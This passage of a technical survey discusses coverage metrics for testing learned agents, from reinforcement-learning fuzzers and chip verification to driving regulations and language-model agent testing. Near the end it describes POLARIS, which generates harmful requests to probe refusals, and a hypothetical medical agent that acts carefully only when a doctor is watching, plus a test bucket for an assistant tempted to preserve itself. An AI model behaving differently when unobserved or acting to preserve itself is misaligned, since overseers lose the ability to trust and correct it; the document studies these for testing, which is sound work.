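| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 1.31 | 11,945 | 3.32 | 291 | 15.19 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1.21 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 140 | 6.33 |
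| G-Model | 1,210 | 0.49 | 1,050 | 1.04 | 188 | 7.92 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 1.21 | 97 | 1.32 | 77 | 3.81 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 1.20 | 7,330 | 5.56 | 195 | 9.02 |

For the walker, random testing found 83 times as many failures as SeqDivFuzz, but it also ran 60 times as many tests, so it found only 1.4 times as many failures per test. In mountain car, random testing found over five times as many failures in total but fewer per test. In these two environments, SeqDivFuzz found fewer failures mostly because it was slower and ran fewer tests. Kang and colleagues instead suggest that it did badly because state coverage has little to do with failures.

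The simulated car allows a fairer comparison because simulation takes up most of the time and every method ran about 2,000 tests. SeqDivFuzz found 77 failures there, while random testing found 157. SeqDivFuzz's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 67% of the mean, but they give no sign that aiming for coverage led to more failures.

The result changes if the tester counts kinds of failure instead of individual failures. Kang and colleagues grouped the failed episodes by the agent's behaviour. For the simulated car, SeqDivFuzz's 77 failures formed 8.4 groups on average, random testing's 157 formed 6.2, and MDPFuzz's 291 formed 2. No method produced fewer than 2 groups in any environment, so 2 may be the lowest number the grouping procedure can give.

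Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the number of failures and the number of groups is about −0.66 for the simulated car and about +0.70 for the walker. However, the methods that found few failures in the walker had also run far fewer tests. With only six methods, neither correlation is strong evidence, but the opposite signs show how easily such a correlation can depend on the environment and the number of tests.

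MDPFuzz's strong results don't show whether coverage guidance works. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of the tool because a replication had found that simpler versions often did better, and they don't say clearly whether the update still measures coverage. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every run on the walker, which looks more like a limit in the program than a measurement.

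In systems of several agents, a test generator can also find many failures but have low coverage. *FairTest* (2026) presents a generator that searches for unfair outcomes among agents acting together, and compares it with another called GMT. In one task, FairTest found about 1,127 failures on average, GMT 546 and random testing 84. Yet in three of the six combinations of task and training algorithm, GMT found far fewer failures than FairTest but they occupied more cells of the state space. In one of these, GMT's coverage was 0.531 and FairTest's was 0.441. Test-set size can't explain this gap, because more failures would normally fill more cells, so FairTest's failures must have been more concentrated.

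The generators in these comparisons differ in many ways besides coverage. None of the comparisons correlates coverage with failures across many test sets of equal size for one agent, so the claim that higher-coverage sets find more failures than other sets of the same size remains largely untested for learned agents.

### Switching the guidance off

MDPFuzz is well suited to testing whether coverage guidance helps, because its coverage score is easy to remove. Without the score, the tool still retains passing tests that earned less reward than the tests they came from, and the rest of the program works as before. Pang and colleagues had reported that the full version found more failures than the version without the score.

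Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce that result with the original code and found several bugs:

- In the task where agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored the final state of each episode where it should have stored the start. New tests therefore began where old ones had ended, which made them very short.
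- In the same task, the program calculated a slightly altered start to measure sensitivity but never ran it.
- For the walker, about 20% of the supposed changes to a test changed nothing.
- The version without coverage existed only for the walker, and it still calculated the coverage it didn't use, which slowed it down.

After the bugs were fixed, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except the simulated car. Results on the landmark task with the bugs left in were similar to those in the original paper, so the original evaluation probably had the same bugs.

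Some of the gain came from speed, since the version without coverage usually ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. To remove this advantage, Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests. They also added cart-pole, lunar lander and a taxi task. The version without coverage still found at least as many failures in all seven tasks. It found 175% more in the aircraft task and 33% more for the simulated car, where coverage had seemed to help before. Both versions beat random testing in every task except lunar lander, where all three methods were about equal.

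The researchers then checked whether poor settings explained this result. They tried three thresholds for what counts as unusual, and 20 combinations of the two other settings. No combination made coverage worthwhile. Most density values were close to either zero or infinity, so changing the threshold hardly affected which tests the program kept.

The replication is strong evidence against MDPFuzz's particular score, but weaker evidence against novelty in general. The score is a product of many ratios, which easily becomes enormous or tiny. When that happens, it can separate episodes into two groups but can't measure well how unusual each one is. The replication also compares the number of failures, not the number of different kinds of failure.

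The main evidence on the other side comes from CureFuzz, which found far fewer failures on all five systems without its novelty score. Both versions ran for 12 hours rather than for equal numbers of tests, but this can hardly explain the drop, since removing the score's calculation should make the program faster and so let it run more tests.

However, the novelty score gives CureFuzz a second criterion for storing passing tests, so removing the score leaves it fewer tests to build on. A third version that stored as many passing tests as the full version, but chose them at random, would have shown whether novelty mattered or only the number of stored tests.

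For the walker, removing the novelty score reduced terrain coverage by 43% and failures by 44%. Failures per terrain covered hardly changed, which suggests that the score mainly stopped the program from repeating terrains. He and colleagues reused Pang and colleagues' code for changing tests, so some of these repeats may come from the bug that left 20% of tests unchanged. If so, a simple check for duplicates might have achieved part of the gain.

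In the later comparison by Kang and colleagues, CureFuzz found more failures per test than random testing in mountain car but fewer for the walker and the simulated car. Kang and colleagues used different versions of the agents and the simulator, so their results don't contradict the original experiment, but they make it less likely that novelty scored by prediction error helps in general.

The success of Prior Random Testing also doesn't show whether tests with higher coverage find more failures, because Lin and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of even spacing from that of the tester's judgement.

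### Evidence from chip verification

The clearest success for novelty comes from hardware. Infineon makes a radar processing unit for driver-assistance systems, and its engineers have a list of functions and internal conditions that tests must reach. Completing the list takes about two million random tests of two hours each, or six months on roughly 1,000 machines. The engineers found afterwards that about 3,000 of those tests would have been enough, but these are hard to identify before running them.

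In *Novelty-Driven Verification*, Blackmore, Hodson and Schaal chose tests with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests a novel test. The researchers described each test by 290 configuration settings, ran the 1,000 most novel tests, retrained the network on all the tests run so far, and repeated the process.

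They tried this on a pool of about 85,500 tests with known results and a list of 5,992 items. Masamba, Eder and Blackmore (2022), in *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification*, tried the same idea on the same unit with a different list, a different novelty detector and less data preparation by experts. The table shows how many tests each study needed.

| Study | Share of the list reached | Random order | Most novel first | Tests saved |
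|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmore and colleagues | 95% | 13,600 | 5,400 | 60% |
| Blackmore and colleagues | 99% | 52,350 | 21,300 | 59% |
| Blackmore and colleagues | 99.95% | 85,150 | 51,800 | 40% |
| Masamba and colleagues | 95% | 12,866 | 9,049 | 30% |
| Masamba and colleagues | 99% | 44,200 | 37,227 | 16% |

The size of the savings depends on how the tests are chosen. Masamba and colleagues also tried a method that learned from earlier results which tests were likely to reach the items not yet covered. On its own, this method saved 6% at the 99% level, less than selecting tests by novelty, which used no results.

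The pool may have made the task easier than it is in practice. Both studies added the roughly 3,000 tests already known to complete the list. These tests made up 3.6% of the pool, compared with 0.15% of the two million tests in a real project. Many of them probably came from a period when engineers were steering the generator towards missing items. If the steering made their settings different from those of ordinary random tests, a novelty detector would pick them out more easily.

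Even without this complication, the result wouldn't carry over to the failures of learned agents. The chip studies measured how fast tests completed a list on which each item counts only once, so avoiding repetition is almost certain to help. But in a count of failures, a hundred near-copies of one failing test count as a hundred failures. The closest equivalent to the chip studies' measure would be the number of kinds of failure found in an agent.

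The chip engineers also had a list of thousands of items to cover, and earlier tests had shown that every item was reachable. An agent may fail in only one or two small regions, which no list describes. Blackmore and colleagues leave open whether novel tests find bugs in the chip any faster.

Training the autoencoder takes about an hour for every 1,000 tests. That is negligible when those tests need 2,000 hours of simulation, but 1,000 cart-pole tests take half a minute, so training takes much longer than running them.

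### Planting faults in agents

When an agent rarely fails, it is hard to compare test sets by the number of failures they find. Most sets of 100 random tests for the cart-pole agent described above contain no failures, so a comparison between them would depend largely on luck. In mutation testing, the tester deals with this by making many versions of the program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault, and counting how many of them a test set exposes. Inozemtseva and Holmes used this method to judge their test sets.

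A tester can damage a learned agent in two ways. One is to alter the trained network, for example by deleting some of its connections. The other is to introduce a mistake into training, such as a wrong reward or too little exploration, and train a new agent. The result is

mutation score = mutants exposed / mutants that behave differently from the original agent.

Suppose the tester makes 20 mutants and four of them act just like the original. If a test set exposes 12 of the other 16, its score is 75%. In practice, the tester rarely knows exactly which mutants act like the original.

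Deciding whether a test set has exposed a mutant is harder than for ordinary programs. Two agents trained the same way with different random seeds may fail on different tests, so a single extra failure is weak evidence. The tester can train, for example, ten healthy agents and ten with the same planted mistake, run the test set on all of them, and count the mutant as exposed only if the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain. With 20 mutants, this requires 210 trained agents. He et al. note that training one agent to drive in a detailed simulator can take more than a month, so testers of such agents may have to settle for altering networks that are already trained.

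He and colleagues mention an early framework of this kind by Lu and colleagues. In 2025, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues introduced another, muPRL. They collected real mistakes from public reinforcement learning code and turned them into rules for planting similar ones. They found that the resulting mutants could be used to distinguish a strong test generator from a weak one.

Mutants would make it possible to test whether coverage predicts fault detection among test sets of equal size. A tester could draw 1,000 sets of 100 cart-pole starts, calculate the coverage of each set, and correlate it with the mutation score. The score counts each kind of planted mistake once, however many tests expose it, so a set would not score higher for containing near-copies of the same test. None of the studies of learned agents described here included this experiment.

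The planted mistakes might not resemble real agents' mistakes. Blackmore and colleagues raise this concern about chips and would prefer to replay a finished project, checking which tests find the bugs that engineers fixed. An agent's developer could similarly keep every version found to have a serious weakness and run new test sets on all of them.

### When coverage is worth pursuing

For learned agents, the evidence shows only that test sets with higher coverage find more failures when their size is allowed to vary, and a tester can get that benefit by running more random tests. Whether coverage still predicts failures among test sets of equal size is unknown. Using coverage to guide test generation has helped in some experiments and made no difference or done harm in others, so a tester should generate tests without it for part of the budget and compare the failures found.

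Coverage is most likely to help when the tester wants different kinds of failure, when failures lie in several separate regions, and when computing a novelty score takes little computation compared with running a simulation. It also helps when nobody knows which tests are hard. Lin and colleagues cite work by Eniser and colleagues in which agents passed a difficult test and then failed an easier one. A search confined to the hardest starting conditions would miss such failures. If the aim is only to find as many failures as possible, searching close to known failures usually works better.

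## How can a tester judge whether simulated test data is adequate?

Whether a test set is good enough depends on the decision the tester has to make. Three decisions are common, and they need different tests:

- To find bugs, the tester wants episodes that fail in as many different ways as possible.
- To choose between two agents, the tester needs starts on which the agents behave differently.
- To estimate the risk in use, the tester needs situations to come up as often as they will in practice, or at least needs to know how far the frequencies differ.

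One test set rarely suits all three. In his 2016 post for Foretellix, Hollander advises against using typical user inputs to look for bugs, because most of them exercise the same few parts of the design. But those inputs are the obvious choice for estimating a failure rate, which depends on how often each situation comes up.

### Coverage and performance

Testers also tend to confuse coverage, which records whether a situation occurred, with performance, which records how well the vehicle did in it. Hollander separated the two in Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019).

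His example for coverage is a test set with 2,000 overtaking manoeuvres. In 500 of them the overtaking car passed on the right, and in 90 it was travelling at 70 to 80 km/h, but none of the 2,000 combined the two. If side and speed were independent, about 22 of the 90 overtakes at that speed would have been on the right, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 billion. Something in the scenario or the generator is probably preventing the combination, so the tester should look for the cause before running another 2,000 tests.

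The gap is easier to fill when another car overtakes the automated vehicle, because the simulator can set the side and the speed directly. When the automated vehicle overtakes, both depend on its own decisions, so the tester can only encourage the missing combination, for example by slowing down the car in front.

Hollander gives an example about performance in which the time to collision fell to 0.7 seconds in 50 of 2,000 runs. That may be a good result if the scenario was extremely difficult, but should probably count as a failure if nothing in it was challenging. He therefore uses a formula that takes the situation into account to convert the raw measurement into a grade between 0 and 1, and reports an error when the grade is below a threshold.

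Someone has to write that formula and choose the threshold, and both may change during a project. Hollander mentions that a team with 10,000 failing runs a night may move the threshold to deal with the worst ones first. The number of failures would then drop even though the agent hadn't changed. To compare versions of an agent, the tester has to grade all the runs with the same formula and threshold.

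### A procedure

The following steps suit most simulated tests of a learned agent:

1. State the operating conditions. For an automated vehicle these make up its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its developer intends it to drive itself.
2. Choose the space and the variables before seeing any results.
3. Fix the grid, the distance, the scale of each variable and the number of tests wanted in each cell.
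4. Report coverage, novelty, criticality and failures separately.
5. Repeat the whole test with several random seeds.
6. Run random tests at the same cost.
7. Check the results again after retraining the agent.

A tester who makes the choices in steps 2 and 3 after seeing the results can raise the score without running another test. Foretellix's *Analyzing metrics*, part of the manual for its testing software, explains how to exclude sections of the test plan, which raises the overall grade. Users can also change the number of hits a bucket needs, again without rerunning anything. Both features have legitimate uses, such as removing a combination that is physically impossible, but a reader of the final score needs a list of what the tester removed and why.

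The coverage score also depends on the formula used to combine buckets. In an example from the manual, one variable has five buckets that need one hit each, and the runs have filled three. Another variable has four buckets that need one hit each and a fifth that needs two. The runs have filled two of the four and hit the fifth once. The average for the two variables is (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%, and the share of filled buckets is 5/10, also 50%. Counting hits instead of filled buckets gives 6/11, or 54.5%. The difference is small, but a project with a 52% target would reach it only by counting hits.

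Reporting the four results separately prevents a good result from hiding a bad one. If a tester averaged coverage with the percentage of episodes passed, a test set with 60% coverage and no failures would score 80%, the same as one with 80% coverage and 80% of episodes passed. The Foretellix software avoids this by recording performance measurements next to the coverage grade but not including them in it.

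A tester needs to repeat runs with different values for two kinds of random seed, one that controls which tests the generator chooses and one that controls what happens in the simulator after a test starts. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, SeqDivFuzz's failure counts varied so much between runs that a tester who ran each generator once could easily have preferred the worse one.

Comparing a generator with random tests shows whether it was worth using. The tester should compare them once with the same number of tests and once with the same computing time, because a slow generator such as SeqDivFuzz can look far worse by one measure than by the other.

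After retraining, the tester can run the new agent from all the old starts. Coverage of the scenario parameter space will stay the same, but the tester has to recalculate coverage of states and behaviour. Some verdicts will probably change too, as they did when Xu and colleagues reran starts from training with the final agent.

To save time, a tester can use the Foretellix software to pick the smallest group of old runs that reaches a given coverage grade, and rerun only those. This is useful for a quick check after a small change, but it discards runs because they revisit a bucket, and one visit often misses a bug. The remaining group is also no longer a random sample, so its failure rate has little meaning.

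### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An automated car is driving on a motorway when another car moves into its lane in front of it. Each test case sets the gap between the cars at that moment, from 0 to 50 metres, and the speed at which the automated car is closing in, from 0 to 20 metres per second. An episode fails if the cars have a collision that full braking would have prevented.

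The tester splits each of the two variables into ten intervals, which gives 100 cells. The tester measures a test's novelty as its distance to the nearest earlier test, after dividing each variable by its range. One set of 1,000 starts is a random sample from recordings of real traffic. The other 1,000 come from a generator that concentrates on the kinds of starts where an earlier version of the agent failed.

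| | Expected use | Failure-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reached, out of 100 | 41 | 78 |
| Median novelty | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.9 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Failures | 0 | 158 |

The failure-seeking set is clearly better for finding bugs. The tester still has to group the 158 failures by what the car did, because they might all come from one mistake, such as braking too late when the other car arrives from the right.

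The failure-seeking set is also more useful for comparing this agent with a new one, since both might well pass all 1,000 tests from expected use. Suppose the new agent fails 90 of the failure-seeking tests. The old agent also failed 70 of those, so the new agent has fixed 88 failures and introduced 20. This comparison favours the new agent, because the generator selected starts based on the weaknesses of an earlier version, which the old agent probably shares, and never searched for weaknesses that only the new agent has. A fairer test would run the generator against the new agent too, with the same budget, and then run both agents on both sets.

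The expected-use set is better for estimating the risk, although it has lower coverage and found no failures. With 1,000 passes in a row, the 3/n rule for stopping gives a failure rate of at most 0.3% per cut-in, not per kilometre, with 95% confidence. This applies only if the recordings are typical of where the car will drive.

In the failure-seeking set, 15.8% of the episodes failed. That isn't the failure rate in use, because the generator ran dangerous cut-ins far more often than they happen in traffic. The tester can correct for this by importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did, and give each failure a weight:

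weight = share of such situations in expected use / share of such situations in the test set.

The table divides the starts by the time to collision at the moment when the other car moves in.

| Time to collision at the start | Share in expected use | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4 seconds | 95% | 100 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 4.9% | 400 | 8 | 0.1225 | 0.98 |
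| Under 2 seconds | 0.1% | 500 | 150 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

The weighted failures add up to 1.28 in 1,000, so the estimated failure rate in use is about 0.13%. The raw rate was more than 120 times that estimate. The eight failures in the middle row contribute more to the risk than the 150 in the bottom row, because the middle row's cut-ins are 49 times as common. A developer who wants to reduce accidents might therefore start with those eight failures.

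However, the estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the generator ran only 100 ordinary cut-ins. All 100 passed, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Since ordinary cut-ins make up 95% of the total, they alone could bring the overall rate to 2.8%. A single failure among them would have counted as 9.5 failures and raised the estimate from 0.13% to 1.08%. The expected-use set adds about 950 ordinary cut-ins, all passes, which lowers the limit for this row to about 0.27%. So the tester gets the best estimate by using the expected-use set for common situations and the failure-seeking set for rare ones.

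The weights are correct only if the tests within each row have the same mix of starts as traffic does. If the generator found one failing start and spent 300 tests on small changes to it, the 150 failures in 500 tests reflect starts close to that one, not all cut-ins under two seconds. The tester would then need to know how likely the generator was to choose each start. The tester usually can't get those probabilities from a generator that keeps altering its earlier tests, so the failures it finds are still worth fixing but don't give a failure rate.

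The shares in expected use are uncertain too. Very tight cut-ins are rare, so the 0.1% figure may come from only a few recordings. If the true share were 0.5%, the estimated failure rate would roughly double, to 0.25%.

### What the simulator and the check leave out

No coverage score includes situations that the simulator cannot produce. Suppose the simulator in the example has only dry roads, where the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A car closing at 20 metres per second then needs 25 metres to slow to the speed of the car in front. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. The car would therefore pass a simulated test with a cut-in at 30 metres, but could crash in the same situation in the rain. The tester could run tests in all 100 cells without finding this out, because none of the cells describes the road surface.

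Adding the road surface as a third variable would solve this problem if the simulator models friction correctly. Differences that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. An agent that steers by camera may react to spray on the lens or to a low sun, but if the simulated images contain neither, the tester has no reason to create a cell for them.

To measure the gap, the tester can repeat some of the simulated tests on a test track and compare the results. Repeating tests that failed in simulation can show only whether the simulator is too pessimistic. The tester also has to repeat tests that passed to find out whether it is too optimistic, which is the more dangerous error. If one in 20 of the simulated passes would fail on the track, repeating 20 of them would give a 64% chance of finding at least one such case, and the tester would need to repeat about 60 for a 95% chance.

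The automatic check for failures can also be incomplete. In the example, it detects only collisions, so an agent that swerves onto the hard shoulder at every cut-in would pass. An agent that stops dead on the motorway would also pass if the simulator contains no traffic behind it. Such an agent might get a better criticality score than a sensible one because it stays further from the car in front.

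Higher coverage doesn't help here, since the check would pass the same behaviour in every new cell. It is more useful to watch some of the passing episodes, starting with those in which the agent behaved most unusually. The tester can also edit a recorded episode to break each requirement in turn, and confirm that the check reports a failure every time. This tests whether the check enforces the listed requirements, but someone still has to notice any that are missing.

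### Rules for automated driving

Regulators have started to ask for evidence of coverage. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical rules. One was among the parties to a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's approvals. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition of approvals.

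The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case. According to HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a safety case combines evidence about the vehicle, the tests and the company's safety management with an argument that the evidence is complete enough to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

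Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main passages on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from presenting the requirements as demanding, but the quoted wording is fairly specific. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and faults in the vehicle's own systems. Assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests, so good coverage in simulation alone may not be enough.

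None of the quoted passages sets a numerical threshold. The manufacturer chooses a measure and a target and has to justify both. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft for the 1998 agreement, also notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance metric with a clear pass mark. Without a fixed threshold, regulators avoid the problem that 90% coverage of a coarse grid may be less meaningful than 40% coverage of a fine one. But a manufacturer could pick a grid on which its existing tests score well, so an assessor should ask when the manufacturer chose the grid and the target.

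The regulation also allows coverage to mean either the scenarios used in a test or the abilities and performance the vehicle demonstrates. This is broader than Hollander's definition, which keeps performance separate. A manufacturer that reports both kinds of coverage should give a separate figure for each, because a combined figure would again let good performance in a few situations make up for untested situations.

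Officials are still working out how to apply these passages. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to evaluate coverage by operating environment, vehicle abilities, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, along with how these four depend on each other. According to a footnote, none of them is enough on its own. In a related proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but the revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Such methods can justify the number of tests behind a claimed failure rate, but they are less useful for deciding how many kinds of scenario are enough.

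A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limitations of each simulation tool they use. Another, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the approval authority identify situations missing from the evidence and request tests of them. This would help catch scenarios the developer forgot, because someone else would be looking for them.

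The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's virtual test results, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

Two industry standards give related guidance. ISO 34502, published in 2022, covers scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Both are mainly about the process and the argument, and neither is a test that a vehicle passes by reaching a certain coverage percentage. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* is more detailed on test cases. It includes methods for evaluating how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the requirements and operating conditions.

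The UN rules will probably also change. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the supporting guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and its drafters planned to submit a revised version in September. The working group on automated driving expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final drafts.

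## Can coverage be measured for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

The rules for automated driving assume that a manufacturer can list the relevant roads, speeds and weather in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of situations for an agent built on a large language model, which reads and writes text and calls tools, such as a program that cancels an order. Developers often train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so the agent is also a learned policy, but the situations it faces are much harder to describe.

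Coverage is harder to measure for a language-model agent than for a cart-pole agent, whose state is four numbers. A language-model agent's state is everything it has read and written so far, plus whatever its tools can change, which no short list of variables can capture. Episodes can also be very long, since testing an agent that runs a company may mean simulating months of business. And testers can't subtract one text from another, so they usually need a second trained network to estimate the distance between two situations.

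### Counting tool calls

Tools are the easiest part to count. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as

tools used in the tests / tools available.

If an agent has ten tools and the tests call three of them, tool coverage is 30%. This is a form of bucket coverage in which 100% is achievable, but one trivial call is enough to cover a tool. *AgentAssay* therefore adds four more scores, for paths, states, boundary inputs and models.

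Code coverage can also be measured, but only for the harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined conditions in this software that depend on the model's output. Of 165 conditions that handle tool actions, existing tests exercised at least one outcome of 101 and every outcome of 63. Better tests could cover the remaining outcomes and still show little about how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

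Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, measured the variety of an agent's tool calls in conversations with simulated customers, which were played by language models. If qᵢ is the share of all calls that go to tool i, and N is the number of tools, then

tool-distribution entropy = −(the sum of qᵢ log₂ qᵢ) / log₂ N.

The score is 0 if the agent always calls the same tool and 1 if it calls all of them equally often. Transition entropy applies the same idea to which tool follows which. Trajectory distance compares pairs of conversations with the same customer goal. It counts the tool calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and averages over all pairs.

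All three scores can fall when the tester adds a test. For example, an agent that has called each of four tools once has a tool-distribution entropy of 1, and a fifth call lowers it to 0.96. Trajectory distance also counts two calls to the same tool as different if their arguments differ, so two searches for the same shoes in different words would be as far apart as a search and a cancellation.

The study is useful mainly because it compares coverage with failures. It tested a shopping agent and an education agent, with 100 conversations in each setting. The simulated customer looked things up through direct software calls, web pages, or both, and the table gives the results in that order.

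| Agent tested | Model playing the customer | Trajectory distance | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-5.4 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.96 | 64, 69, 79 |
| Shopping | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.92, 0.94, 0.97 | 48, 51, 55 |
| Education | GPT-5.4 | 0.63, 0.62, 0.68 | 30, 24, 34 |
| Education | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67, 0.64, 0.68 | 26, 23, 30 |

In every row, the customer with the higher trajectory distance also exposed more failures. The number of conversations was the same each time, so test-set size is less likely to explain this result than in many of the comparisons for other learned agents.

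However, each row has only three customers, and they differed in more than coverage. In one conversation, the customer that used only web pages gave account details that the agent hadn't asked for, and so missed a failure that a more realistic customer exposed. The pattern also doesn't hold between rows. For shopping, Qwen's best customer had a slightly higher trajectory distance than GPT-5.4's (0.97 against 0.96) but found 55 failures instead of 79. The failure counts also depend on one language model that graded the replies and another that merged duplicates. Lu, Shea and colleagues suggest using the coverage scores as an easily computed guide to how well a simulator finds failures. Their results support this for comparing simulators on the same agent, but not for setting a single target for every agent.

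*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) instead measures what existing tests of tool safety miss. It derives rules from a benchmark and checks how well they hold as a generator produces 10 to 100 new test cases. The paper concludes that generating more test cases broadens coverage but complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

### Coverage relative to another test set

One way to get a denominator for coverage is to take it from someone else's tests. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) did this for POLARIS, a program that generates harmful requests to check whether a language model refuses them.

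POLARIS starts from four Chinese regulatory documents and the published rules of nine AI companies. It uses a language model to translate the rules into logical formulas, then builds a graph linking the people, objects and actions in the formulas. A random walk through the graph gives the outline of a violation, such as a user posing as a screenwriter to research a cyberattack. A language model then turns the outline into a request.

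To compare requests, the researchers used a network that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance d between two requests is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between their lists. If B is the baseline, an existing set of requests, and G is the generated set, then

coverage of B by G = the sum of wᵢ over all requests in B that lie within a distance τ of some request in G.

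The weight wᵢ is the distance from request i to its k-th nearest neighbour in B, divided by the sum of these distances for all requests in B. Unusual requests therefore get more weight than near-copies. Suppose a baseline has four similar requests with neighbour distances of 0.1 each and one unusual request with a distance of 0.6. Covering only the four similar requests gives 40% coverage, and covering only the unusual one gives 60%. Without weights, the scores would be 80% and 20%.

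Novelty is the same measure taken in reverse:

novelty of G = 1 − coverage of G by B.

Both scores have a maximum of 100%, relative to the chosen baseline. The table shows the percentages for three of the ten baselines. SOS-Bench consists of requests that involve scientific knowledge.

| Baseline | Coverage, τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 | Novelty, τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
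| AdvBench | 96.1 | 100 | 100 | 82.8 | 50.4 | 16.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 39.6 | 73.2 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 65.4 | 23.4 |
| SOS-Bench | 8.9 | 54.2 | 94.9 | 99.1 | 92.5 | 62.9 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the generated requests cover 96% of AdvBench but only 9% of SOS-Bench. With a different threshold, the same requests cover 95% of SOS-Bench. A tester therefore has to report the baseline, the threshold and the embedding along with the score. Varying k from 1 to 30 made much less difference.

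With a fixed baseline, coverage can't fall when the tester adds a generated request or rise when the tester repeats one. Novelty can fall when the tester adds a familiar request, because it is a share of the generated set. Irrelevant requests can also raise novelty, so a generator could score close to 100% by asking varied, harmless questions about cooking. POLARIS mostly avoids this, since about 93% of its requests matched the rules they were meant to break. But when the researchers had a larger model write the requests, novelty rose and coverage fell against almost every baseline. They interpreted this as greater creativity, though the scores alone can't distinguish creativity from drift into irrelevance. Neither score can reveal a danger that is missing from both sets.

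The study doesn't establish that higher coverage finds more failures. POLARIS drew more harmful replies than existing benchmarks from most of the models tested, but the researchers equalized the number of requests only when comparing it with an automated rival. When they removed the graph from POLARIS, they compared coverage and novelty rather than harmful replies. The study also deals with single requests to chat models. Measuring coverage for an agent that acts over many steps, in a physical simulator or with software tools, would require a distance between whole episodes.

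### Hollander's map for alignment

Hollander returned to bucket coverage in Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026), where alignment means that a model does what the people responsible for it intend. He started from a finding by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude. Training Claude on examples of good behaviour barely reduced misaligned behaviour, but training it on documents about its principles and on fictional stories cut misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three. Hollander proposes using a coverage map to decide which stories to write and which situations to test.

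The tester builds the map from dimensions such as the type of temptation, the agent's role, the severity of the situation and the principle at stake. They list values for each dimension, cross two dimensions at a time to form buckets, and randomise the others. Six dimensions of five values each give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of values.

Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) gives an example of why crossing coverage attributes helps. A medical agent is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners otherwise, because the severe cases in its training were also the ones with a doctor present. Tests could cover severe cases and unsupervised cases separately and still miss the problem, but a bucket for severe cases without a doctor would expose it.

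For each bucket, the tester records coverage, which is the number of runs relative to the number planned, and the failure rate. Hollander illustrates this with invented numbers:

| Bucket | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| Assistant tempted to preserve itself | 1.1% | 100% |
| Researcher tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

The first bucket has the lowest failure rate but also the least evidence. If the plan was 1,000 runs per bucket, the first had 230 runs and about one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%, so the tester couldn't tell whether it was safer than the second.

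Developers use the map for training as well as testing. They train the model on a few stories for each bucket, test it, and write more stories for the areas where it fails. They then train it by reinforcement learning on long tasks and test every bucket again, in case that training has undone the earlier work. If they can't repair a bucket at that point, they go back to the version before reinforcement learning, repair the bucket there, and repeat the reinforcement learning.

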